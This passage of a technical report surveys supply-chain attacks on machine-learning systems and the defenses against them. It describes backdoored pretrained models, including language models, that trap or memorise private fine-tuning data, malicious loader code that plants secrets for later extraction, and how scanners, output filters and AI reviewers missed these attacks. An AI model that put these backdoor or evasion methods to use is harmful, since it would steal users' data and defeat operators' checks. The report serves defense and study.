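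Song and colleagues tested four methods on five datasets: CIFAR-10, two sets of face photographs (Labeled Faces in the Wild and FaceScrub), forum posts on 20 topics (20 Newsgroups), and IMDB film reviews. The table shows their results for a model trained to tell men from women in FaceScrub. The model's normal accuracy was 97.44 percent. The stolen pictures were grayscale and measured 50 by 50 pixels.

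| Where the data hides | What the thief needs | Pictures stored | Average error per pixel, out of 255 | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest bits of the weights | The model file | About 460 | 0 | −0.11 |
| The sizes of the weights | The model file | 200 | 15 | −0.16 |
| The signs of the weights (plus or minus) | The model file | 25 | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| The model's answers to made-up pictures | Permission to send requests | 17 | 11.4 | −0.50 |

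The figure of 460 pictures is our own estimate. Song and colleagues found room for 9.2 million bits, which we divided by the 20,000 bits that an uncompressed picture of this kind takes. More pictures would fit if they were compressed.

In the last method, the malicious code adds made-up pictures to the training set, with labels that encode the stolen data. The thief later sends the same made-up pictures to the finished model and reads the answers. This model has only two possible answers, so each request yields one bit. Recovering one stolen picture at reduced quality takes 10,000 requests, and recovering all 17 takes 170,000. Limiting how many requests each customer can send would slow the thief considerably.

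The text model, trained on 20 Newsgroups, had 2.6 million weights, and its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced 22 of the 32 bits in each weight. The replaced bits provided about 7 megabytes of space, which held 70 percent of the training documents in compressed form.

These figures depend on 32-bit weights. Many models now come in 16-bit formats, and converting a model to one of them, bfloat16, removes the lowest 16 bits of every weight, along with any data hidden in the lowest 8. The signs would survive, and in a model with 100 million weights they could hold up to 12.5 megabytes. The largest model tested had 2.6 million weights, so it is unclear from these tests how much data a model with billions could hold before its accuracy suffered.

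### Pretrained models that capture later data

Most companies download a pretrained large model and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) rather than train one from scratch. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an attacker can alter the pretrained weights so that they record some of this data, even when all of the victim's software is genuine.

The attack relies on an ordinary feature of training. With inputs *x*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, a unit of the kind used here responds only if *w* · *x* + *b* is above zero. When an example makes the unit respond, training corrects the weights and the constant by

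Δ*w* = −*ηgx* and Δ*b* = −*ηg*

Here *η* is the learning rate and *g* measures how strongly the model's error depends on the unit. Dividing Δ*w* by Δ*b* gives *x*, the example. If the constant falls by 0.5 and the weight for one pixel falls by 0.2, that pixel had the value 0.4. The attacker knows the original weights, so they can calculate both changes from the fine-tuned model.

In a normal network, thousands of later corrections would blur this record. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed "data traps", units that close after catching one example because the first correction is so large that the unit stops responding for the rest of training. A trap closes properly if the model misclassifies the captured example, which happens with probability 1 − 1/*C* when there are *C* categories. That is 99.9 percent for our classifier's 1,000 categories. It is 90 percent for the ten categories of CIFAR-10,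 so the 64 traps in one small test network should have caught about 58 pictures. Some traps also catch two examples at once and record a mixture.

Larger networks were harder to alter. Feng and Tramèr altered ViT, an image model, and BERT, a text model, and recovered dozens of training examples. The images were gray but recognizable, and many of the sentences were nearly perfect. The altered models were less accurate than clean ones, reaching 83 percent on a set of object photographs and 78 percent on a set of questions. Traps that failed to close could ruin a model, and the published results exclude runs in which this happened. A victim whose fine-tuning failed would presumably try again with other settings.

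The attack on the large models required the fine-tuned weights. The researchers recovered a training image from a small network without its weights, using fewer than 10,000 requests.

The attacker changes the model's weights without substituting a software component, so checking every package would find nothing wrong. A fingerprint of the weights would expose an altered copy of a well-known model, and another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), recommends that publishers release such fingerprints. Fingerprints offer no protection if the original publisher is the attacker.

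Altered weights are also less selective than altered code, because a trap in the weights captures whatever training data happens to activate it, while code can search the data for something valuable.

### Newer attacks on fine-tuning

Feng and Tramèr tested only fine-tuning that adjusts the whole model. Many developers now use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA fine-tuning that recovers private fine-tuning data by tampering with both the pretrained model and the LoRA modules.

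Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, applied the attack to language models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The attacker trains a model to repeat questions from its training data when it receives a special instruction, then publishes the model. When a company fine-tunes this model on private questions and answers, the behavior carries over to the new data, so the attacker can retrieve the private questions by sending the instruction to the company's service.

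In realistic conditions, the attacker recovered up to 76.3 percent of 5,000 questions word for word, or about 3,800. When the attacker already knew all the words that the questions began with, the best result rose to 94.9 percent. The attacker tried between 50 and 300 possible opening words and collected 2,000 replies for each word kept, so a full attempt could need several hundred thousand requests.

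The attack works because some fine-tuning software trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Several open-source tools, including Hugging Face's TRL, did this by default. Training only on the answers would remove the cause that Zhang and colleagues identify.

Li and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a substituted component. They found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generating models on Hugging Face require developers to run code that comes with the model. They wrote a malicious version of such code. While a victim fine-tunes the model offline, the code finds passwords, keys and similar strings in the training text and makes the model memorize them. Once the victim puts the model online, the attacker retrieves the strings through ordinary requests.

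The researchers planted artificial secrets in three collections of text and fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

| Training text | Secrets recovered exactly | Loss in performance on the normal task |
|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises | 98.4% | 1.0% |
| Medical questions | 100% | 2.4% |
| Office emails | 99.1% | 2.9% |

An earlier attack that altered only the weights recovered none of these secrets. A random key has no meaning or grammar that would make it easier to learn, and it may appear only once in the training data, so a model will rarely memorize it unless something forces it to.

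The artificial secrets were a fairly easy test, since the researchers knew their forms in advance. A separate test on real emails from Enron, an American energy company, was harder. The code found about 99 percent of the sensitive passages, although roughly one in six of the passages it flagged was a false alarm. The model's capacity was a tighter limit than the code's ability to find secrets. When the planted secrets' share of the text rose from about 0.37 percent, the level in the main tests, to 0.68 percent, recovery fell to 67 percent, or 85 percent for a larger model with 8 billion weights.

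This would be a substitution only if the malicious code arrived in an update of a model that developers already trusted.

### Defenses tested in these experiments

The best-studied defense is differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise to the model updates during training. It guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, apart from a small allowance. A lower *ε* gives more privacy but requires more noise. The factor is about 55 when *ε* is 4 and about 3,000 when it is 8.

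In the tests by Li and colleagues, differential privacy with an *ε* of 4 reduced recovery to zero but erased more than half of the model's gains from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also found that differential privacy reduced leakage but substantially lowered quality. Companies have sometimes chosen a much higher *ε* because known attacks achieved far less than the theory allowed. Feng and Tramèr showed that an altered pretrained model can bring the actual leakage close to the theoretical limit, so such a high *ε* is unsafe if the model comes from an untrusted source.

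Differential privacy has a further weakness against malicious code that it does not have against altered weights. The software that adds the noise runs in the same process as the malicious code, and Li and colleagues argue that the code could switch the noise off.

Other defenses did worse:

- Training for longer made the attack by Zhang and colleagues more effective, because the model learned the private questions better.
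- Testing a model with a similar instruction exposed a backdoor that used plain English. An altered model gave up 26.7 percent of the questions, against 4.6 percent for a clean one. When the attacker used a nonsense phrase instead, the same test got only 6.2 percent and would probably have missed the backdoor.
- An output filter designed to catch harmful content let 23 percent of the stolen secrets through in plain form and 94 percent once the attacker disguised them.
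- Four code scanners raised no alerts about the code by Li and colleagues, and two AI models failed to recognize the theft in 30 reviews.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person who carefully traced the flow of data through the code might find the attack. They also recommend removing keys and passwords from the data before training. That would work against both altered code and altered weights, but it protects only the kinds of secret that the operator's search can recognize, so it would not protect private photographs.

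### What thieves have taken so far

According to published analyses, real substitutions that involved theft mostly targeted credentials, as in the attacks on PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM. An exception is the email tool postmark-mcp, which copied users' messages. Most of the evidence that a substituted component can steal training data comes from experiments, in which the researchers had already installed the component and often knew what they were looking for.

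Credentials are an easier target than training data because they are small and stored in predictable places. A training dataset can run to terabytes, and its value depends on finding someone who wants it. Hiding data in a model takes even longer, since the thief has to wait for the victim to finish training and release the model.

The 2025 attacks on Ray clusters come closest to being a case of training-data theft through a substituted component, but reports differ on whether the attackers took any datasets, and the attackers did not substitute any software components.

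The record probably understates how much training data has been stolen through compromised components. An attacker who used a compromised package to steal a cloud key could use the key weeks later to download a company's training data. The storage logs would show files being read with a valid key, and the company might never connect the theft to a package it had since removed.

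## What prevention and detection can and cannot catch

A component can come from its stated source and still behave improperly. A check of who published XZ Utils would have passed the backdoored versions, because the publisher was one of the project's maintainers. Conversely, a copy of Pillow from an unknown website might resize photographs perfectly. Checking a component's origin usually gives a clear yes or no, but only about where it came from. Operators care about how the component behaves, and checks of behavior find only the problems that somebody thought to look for.

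### Controls on origin

| Control | An attack it stops | An attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | A malicious new release that the installer would otherwise fetch | A malicious file added to the old release |
| File hash | Any change to a file after the operator recorded its hash | A file that was already malicious at that point |
| Delayed adoption | Malware that somebody finds within the delay | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
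| Trusted publishing | An upload with a stolen permanent password | A hijacked release system |
| Signature | A change to the file after its publisher signed it | Harmful code from the rightful signer |
| Provenance record | A build from the wrong source, if somebody checks | A harmful change in the right source |
| Reproducible build | Tampering on the build machine | Harmful source code |
| Component inventory | None on its own, but it speeds up the search for victims | Code that the list leaves out |

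A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. A lock file lists every package a service needs, including transitive dependencies, with an exact version and hash for each. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it doesn't match. The fake torchtriton had the right name but different contents, so it would have failed this check. According to PyPI's April 2026 incident report on LiteLLM, the common command `pip freeze` does not create a proper lock file because it records versions without hashes.

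Developers still have to update the lock file from time to time, and malware can get in when they do. Setting the installer to ignore any version less than three days old reduces that risk. In March 2026, according to PyPI, the time from upload to quarantine was 2 hours and 32 minutes for LiteLLM, though other accounts give 40 minutes. It was 3 hours and 42 minutes for Telnyx, a telephony package that the same campaign compromised three days later. Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times. A three-day delay would have protected the installations that were fetching whatever version was newest, which PyPI estimates were 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations.

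GitHub now applies a three-day delay by default in Dependabot, its automatic dependency updater, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. Security fixes are exempt because delaying them would leave known flaws open. Such exceptions carry some risk. Ultralytics released version 8.3.42 to remove a miner, but that version still contained it, so anyone who skipped a delay to get the fix would have installed the miner.

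A delay also works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. The XZ Utils backdoor stayed hidden for about five weeks. In March, a user found the LiteLLM malware because his computer froze. If everyone waited three days to install new releases, discovery would depend more on the security firms that scan new uploads, and they might miss code that stays inactive at first.

Trusted publishing would probably have prevented the March uploads, which relied on permanent credentials. It did not help in October, when the attacker used the release system's own short-lived credentials. Projects that use trusted publishing can also attach signed build records, so a release without one stands out. The last two malicious Ultralytics versions had no such records. An automatic comparison with the approved repository name would also have caught the extra hyphen in the build record of LiteLLM's October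 container image.

To check a reproducible build, several parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that more than 96 percent of packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, pass such tests. The contaminated build cache at Ultralytics would have produced a mismatch, as long as the other builders did not use the same cache. Even a simple comparison with its public source would have exposed the March version of LiteLLM. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, treats the difference between the package and its source as the main warning sign from the attack.

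A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lets an operator check within minutes whether any of its services contain a package reported as compromised. The inventory can miss code that a model or package downloads while running.

### PyPI's limit on old releases

Pinning a package to an exact version used to give less protection than it seemed to. PyPI doesn't let a publisher replace a file, but one release can contain many files for different operating systems and Python versions, and until July 2026 a publisher could add more at any time. An attacker with a stolen credential could therefore have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. An installer given that exact version but no hash might have selected the new file because it was a better match for the machine.

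PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which prevents attackers from adding malicious files to them (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Its developers merged the change on July 8. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method, but saw no technical obstacle to one before the change.

The idea of restricting new files on existing PyPI releases dates from January 2024. It stalled because some projects added such files when a new version of Python came out. After the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks, PyPI's staff found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Some maintainers reported in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, that the rule broke their automated tests on PyPI's practice site.

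PyPI's rule against adding files to older releases does not affect new releases, which the attackers used in the LiteLLM and Ultralytics cases. A project that publishes every week always has at least one release recent enough to accept more files. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because there is no standard way to check whether a release has closed to new files. A lock file with hashes protects against added files regardless of the release's age.

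PyPI has also tightened its rules on package files. A package is a compressed archive, and a badly formed archive can unpack differently in different programs, so a scanner might examine one set of files while the installer installs another. PyPI (2025) announced that it would reject archives with duplicate file names or conflicting lists of contents, and that from February 2026 it would also reject packages whose contents differ from their own file list.

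### Signing models

Model files need similar protection. In the paper behind their conference slides, Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers sign models with Sigstore, a system already in use for ordinary software. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this account to a new signing key. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
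3. The publisher signs the model's hash with the key, then no longer needs the key.
4. A public log records the signing. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can remove an entry.

The publisher has no permanent key for a thief to steal. Users can check that they have the same model as everyone else, and publishers can watch the public log for signatures they didn't make. This protects against modified uploads and against tampering by the site that hosts the model. Someone who can log in as the publisher can still sign a malicious model, but the signature will be recorded in the log.

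Most of the work lies in computing the hash. To speed this up for a large model, the software splits it into pieces *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, hashes them separately and then hashes the list of results:

*H*(*H*(*C*₁) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*C*ₙ))

On a machine with 128 processor cores, hashing and signing took 1.4 seconds for Gemma-2B (14 gigabytes) and 32 minutes for Llama-3.1-405B (2,276 gigabytes). To check the signature, a user has to compute the hash again and then verify it, which takes about 6 milliseconds more. The operator could do this for our classifier's 14-megabyte model every time a server starts. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B, a half-hour check at every start would make it hard to add servers quickly. The operator could instead check the model once on arrival, but would miss any later change in its own storage.

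Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that sites such as Hugging Face can build signing into their upload process and, based on their own measurements, that the overhead is acceptable. They are responding to objections that machine-learning tools change too quickly for a signing standard and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. Signing needs to be nearly automatic, since publishers have mostly ignored earlier options. Fewer than 2 percent of models on Hugging Face used its existing signing feature, and PyPI dropped an older kind of signature partly because so few projects used it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a finished tool in April 2025 that handles any model format.

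Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature gives no information about what a model does or how its publisher trained it. It also covers only the files the publisher signed. Arif and colleagues exploited this in their wrapper attack by changing unsigned files. They say publishers rarely sign the whole bundle, because developers treat templates and settings as code they may freely edit. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that operators fine-tune models and combine them with adapters and prompt templates, sometimes while the service is running, and that a signature on the original model doesn't cover the result.

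Liu and Tsai studied another gap, in the verification of quantized language models. Many people run these models, whose weights take up only about 4 bits each so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party often makes the quantized copy and can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that the copy was faithfully converted from the original. To prove that, somebody would have to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

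Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it from the record, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment. For four repositories that published most of their details, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the listed information. When they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on standard PC processors. One compiler setting also removed the differences between the machines they tested and reduced quality by only 0.06 percent.

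An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until somebody quantizes it. Repeating the conversion would reproduce the harmful copy exactly, so a match doesn't show that the copy is safe.

### Limits on what a component can do

Controls on behavior assume that a malicious component may get through, and try to contain or expose it.

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs. Our classifier's server has to read one model file, so its access key should open that file and not the folder of training photographs beside it. LiteLLM's agents broke this rule in October, when a token meant for proposing code changes gave control of every repository. Least privilege can't protect data that a component needs for its job, such as the users' photographs that Pillow resizes.

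Isolation runs components in separate processes or containers, which would keep a contaminated copy of the image library Pillow away from the scores and the threshold. The library could still save copies of users' photographs.

Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder for a substituted component to send out copied data. If a classifier's server needs to contact only a few known machines, such as a model store and a log server, the operator can block everything else. This would have stopped the compromised Ultralytics package from downloading its cryptocurrency miner. The block has to include DNS, which the malicious torchtriton package used to send out stolen files. A LiteLLM gateway is harder to restrict because it connects to the servers of many outside companies. These limits also don't stop data from leaving in a service's ordinary replies, as in the Sleepy Pickle demonstration, or in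 the weights of a published model.

Resource monitoring is most useful against cryptocurrency miners. Processor time per photograph is a better signal than total processor use, which rises and falls with the number of users. A server that can handle ten photographs a second needs about 0.1 seconds for each. If six arrive every second and a miner takes another 30 percent of the processor, the apparent processor time per photograph rises to 0.15 seconds. The operator should measure this from outside the Python process, since malicious code inside it could falsify the figures. This monitoring would not catch password theft, because copying a password takes almost no processor time.

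An operator can also compare intermediate values with those from a trusted copy of the pipeline. For a black pixel, the correct scaling step gives −1, while the contaminated one described earlier gives 0. This shows which step went wrong, whereas a wrong label could have many causes. ML-EXray, the source of the accuracy figures for badly prepared images, is a tool for such comparisons.

The trusted copy must not share the suspect component, because if both pipelines install the same contaminated Pillow, their values will agree. The comparison also has to allow for small rounding differences between machines, and an attacker can keep changes small enough to fall within that allowance. When Liu and Tsai compared quantized files made on different systems, random tampering with up to about 0.2 percent of the weights could pass as normal variation. Their statistical tests did not detect a targeted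 change to the part of the model that represents words.

### Testing with known inputs

The simplest test of behavior is to send the service inputs whose correct outputs the operator already knows. Suppose a corrupted component changes the output for a share *p* of all inputs. One random test misses the corruption with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

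1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each test has a probability *p* of 0.001 of hitting an affected input and the operator runs 1,000 tests, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A batch of that size would average one hit, but more than a third of such batches would have none.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance of detection with 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
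| 2% | Almost 100% | 149 |
| 0.6% | 99.8% | 498 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 29,956 |

The first two rows fit the earlier example of a component that turns dark photographs on their side. Dark photographs make up 2 percent of all photographs, and the rotation changes the label of perhaps 30 percent of them, or 0.6 percent of the total. A tester who compares only labels needs 498 photographs, but one who compares the model's scores needs only 149 because the scores can reveal every rotated photograph.

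The tests have to be independent and resemble real traffic. If a component always treats a given photograph the same way, repeating the same 1,000 photographs every day for a month amounts to only 1,000 tests. Repetition does help show when a component changed, so an operator might keep some photographs fixed and replace the rest each day. A test set with no dark photographs would never reveal the rotation, however large the set was.

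The calculation doesn't help against a secret trigger, because the attacker controls how often the trigger appears. The formula still holds, but *p* is then the trigger's share of the test inputs, which is practically zero. In the ImpNet experiment, the contaminated compiler's trigger could be any of 2³⁰⁰ image patterns. A million random patterns would have about 5 chances in 10⁸⁵ of including the right one. The attacker, who knows the pattern, can put it in every photograph they send.

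Some malicious code also behaves differently during tests. The wrapper by Arif and colleagues does nothing on a machine that lacks the secret key. Testers should therefore send known inputs to the live service through the same route as ordinary requests.

Rerunning real requests is a better defense against triggers. The operator processes a random 1 percent of requests again with independent software and compares the results, without needing to know what the trigger looks like. If the attacker sends 100 photographs with the trigger, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If the attacker needs only one successful request, the chance of catching it is 1 percent. Rerunning requests adds about 1 percent to the computing bill, plus the cost of maintaining a second pipeline, and gives a second system access to users' private data.

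Liu and Tsai apply similar reasoning to spot checks of a model file. If an attacker has changed 1,000 of a million blocks, checking about 3,000 random blocks gives a 95 percent chance of finding a change. If the attacker has changed only ten, the inspector has to check more than a quarter of the file to have the same chance.

### Proving that users stay separate

The batch-isolation checker, which Küchler and colleagues used to find accidental leaks between users, examines a model's whole computation graph before deployment, including the parts that run only when a trigger appears. It therefore doesn't need to find the trigger.

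The checker gives each user in the batch a number. For every value in the calculation, it records the lowest and highest numbers among the users whose data could have influenced it. A value that comes only from user 3 has the range (3, 3). Multiplying it by a weight leaves the range unchanged, because weights don't belong to any user. Adding a value from user 5 widens it to (3, 5). At the end, everything in user 3's output must have the range (3, 3), or the checker reports a possible leak.

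Recording two numbers uses far fewer resources than listing every user who influenced a value, and it is enough to distinguish one user from several. The range between them can widen but never narrow, so later operations can't erase a leak from the record. But the checker can raise false alarms. If a model added another user's value and then subtracted it, the checker would still report a leak.

A model that passes has a mathematical guarantee that each user's output depends only on that user's input. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

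- The server forms batches correctly and returns each row to the right user.
- The compiler turns the graph into machine instructions without changing what it does.
- Software outside the graph keeps stored data, such as a language model's cache, separate for each user.
- A user's position in the batch is random or unrelated to what the user sent.
- The sizes of inputs and outputs are not secret.

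The method also ignores timing, which can sometimes reveal information about other users. A substituted batching package would break the first assumption and a contaminated compiler would break the second, so the guarantee covers the model but not the software around it. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the answers are right, so a backdoor that changes only the attacker's own result would pass.

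Küchler and colleagues advise operators to check every version they use, because each proof holds for only one set of input sizes. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes, and each version needs checking only once. The checker's limited coverage is a bigger problem. It reached no result for most of the Hugging Face files and doesn't yet work for models whose structure changes as they run.

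### Runtime extensions

AiSpy, the experimental extension that changes numbers inside the runtime, would pass every check on its origin if its publisher signed it and built it reproducibly. Rahaman and colleagues argue that such checks authenticate a package but do not restrict what it does to tensors. The malware scanners also missed AiSpy, and a detector based on timing and summaries of each layer's activity scored 0.492, where guessing would score 0.5.

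Inspecting the finished model also failed to reveal the attack in one test, where the clean and attacked versions of an image network both had 49 operations and took up 42.65 megabytes. The graph that runs is harder to inspect because the runtime rearranges it to suit the hardware and settings. Rahaman and colleagues point out that no official version exists for comparison.

These results show that several common checks miss the extension, but an operator can still limit its opportunities to run. AiSpy cannot run in a service that loads no outside extensions, and Rahaman and colleagues recommend turning off unused extension interfaces. Loading no outside extensions often makes models slower, because many extensions exist to speed them up on particular hardware. An operator who builds a reduced version of the runtime must also rebuild and test it after every security fix.

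Isolation also slows the pipeline, because an isolated extension would have to work on copies of the tensors. Rahaman and colleagues argue that this copying would defeat the purpose of an accelerator. The delay depends heavily on where the boundary is. Suppose a machine copies 10 gigabytes a second. A photograph shrunk for our classifier takes up about 150 kilobytes and can be copied in 15 microseconds, so keeping Pillow separate from the model adds almost no copying time. During training, the corrections for a model with 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Copying them would take 1.4 seconds in each direction at every step, which could easily double the length of a training run.

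Rahaman and colleagues suggest several controls that would preserve more of the speed. A trusted layer in the runtime could limit each extension to the tensors it needs, or rerun a sample of steps on independent software. Both require changes to the runtime and would have to distinguish abuse from honest optimization, which often involves the same operations. Measuring a machine's energy use or data traffic from outside could also help, but it is unclear whether the small changes made by a substituted component would show up.

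### Matching controls to attacks

| Route or harm | Most useful controls | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike package | Lock file with hashes, list of approved packages | A lookalike that somebody approves |
| Malicious contributor | Code review, delayed adoption, isolation | Code that stays hidden for months |
| Stolen publishing credential | Trusted publishing, build records, delayed adoption | An attacker who also controls the release system |
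| Compromised build system | Reproducible builds, automatic check of the source repository | A harmful change in the genuine source |
| Insider or intruder in the operator's own systems | Least privilege, approval by a second person, signature checks at startup | Someone who can approve and sign changes alone |
| Corrupted pre-processing | Known inputs, comparison with a trusted copy | Rare or secret triggers |
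| Altered threshold or reply | Tests of the whole service, signed settings files, records of changes | Changes that stay inactive during tests |
| Mixed-up users | Batch-isolation checker, tests with several accounts | Rare faults in software outside the model |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Limits on outgoing traffic, processor time per request | A miner that uses very little |
| Theft of data or credentials | Least privilege, limits on outgoing traffic | Data hidden in replies or weights |

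### After a compromise

Removing the malicious package is not enough. Datadog Security Labs advises operators to assume that any machine or build job that installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM or Telnyx exposed all its credentials. It also tells them to look for programs the attacker left behind, unusual outgoing traffic and activity in their clusters. Speed matters, since the October attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours. A sensible order of response is:

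1. Disconnect the affected machines, but leave them switched on if possible, because their memory may contain evidence. Stop automatic installations and releases so that the component can't spread.
2. Revoke the exposed credentials from a clean machine, starting with any that can create or approve others. Replacing a key in a settings file does not revoke it, as LiteLLM's leaked master key showed.
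3. Save logs, network records and copies of the malicious files before anyone cleans up. If a second person is available, this can happen at the same time as the first two steps.
4. Find every copy. The component may be in container images, build caches and developers' laptops as well as on the servers.
5. Search for new accounts, scheduled tasks and programs that would let the attacker return.
6. Rebuild the affected systems from versions that predate the attack, with empty caches. Before publishing anything new, find out how the attacker got in. Ultralytics released a second contaminated version because it had not done so.
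7. Repair the damage. If the component may have changed answers, rerun the affected requests on a clean system and correct any decisions that depended on them. Keep the affected logs out of future training data, and tell users whose data may have leaked.
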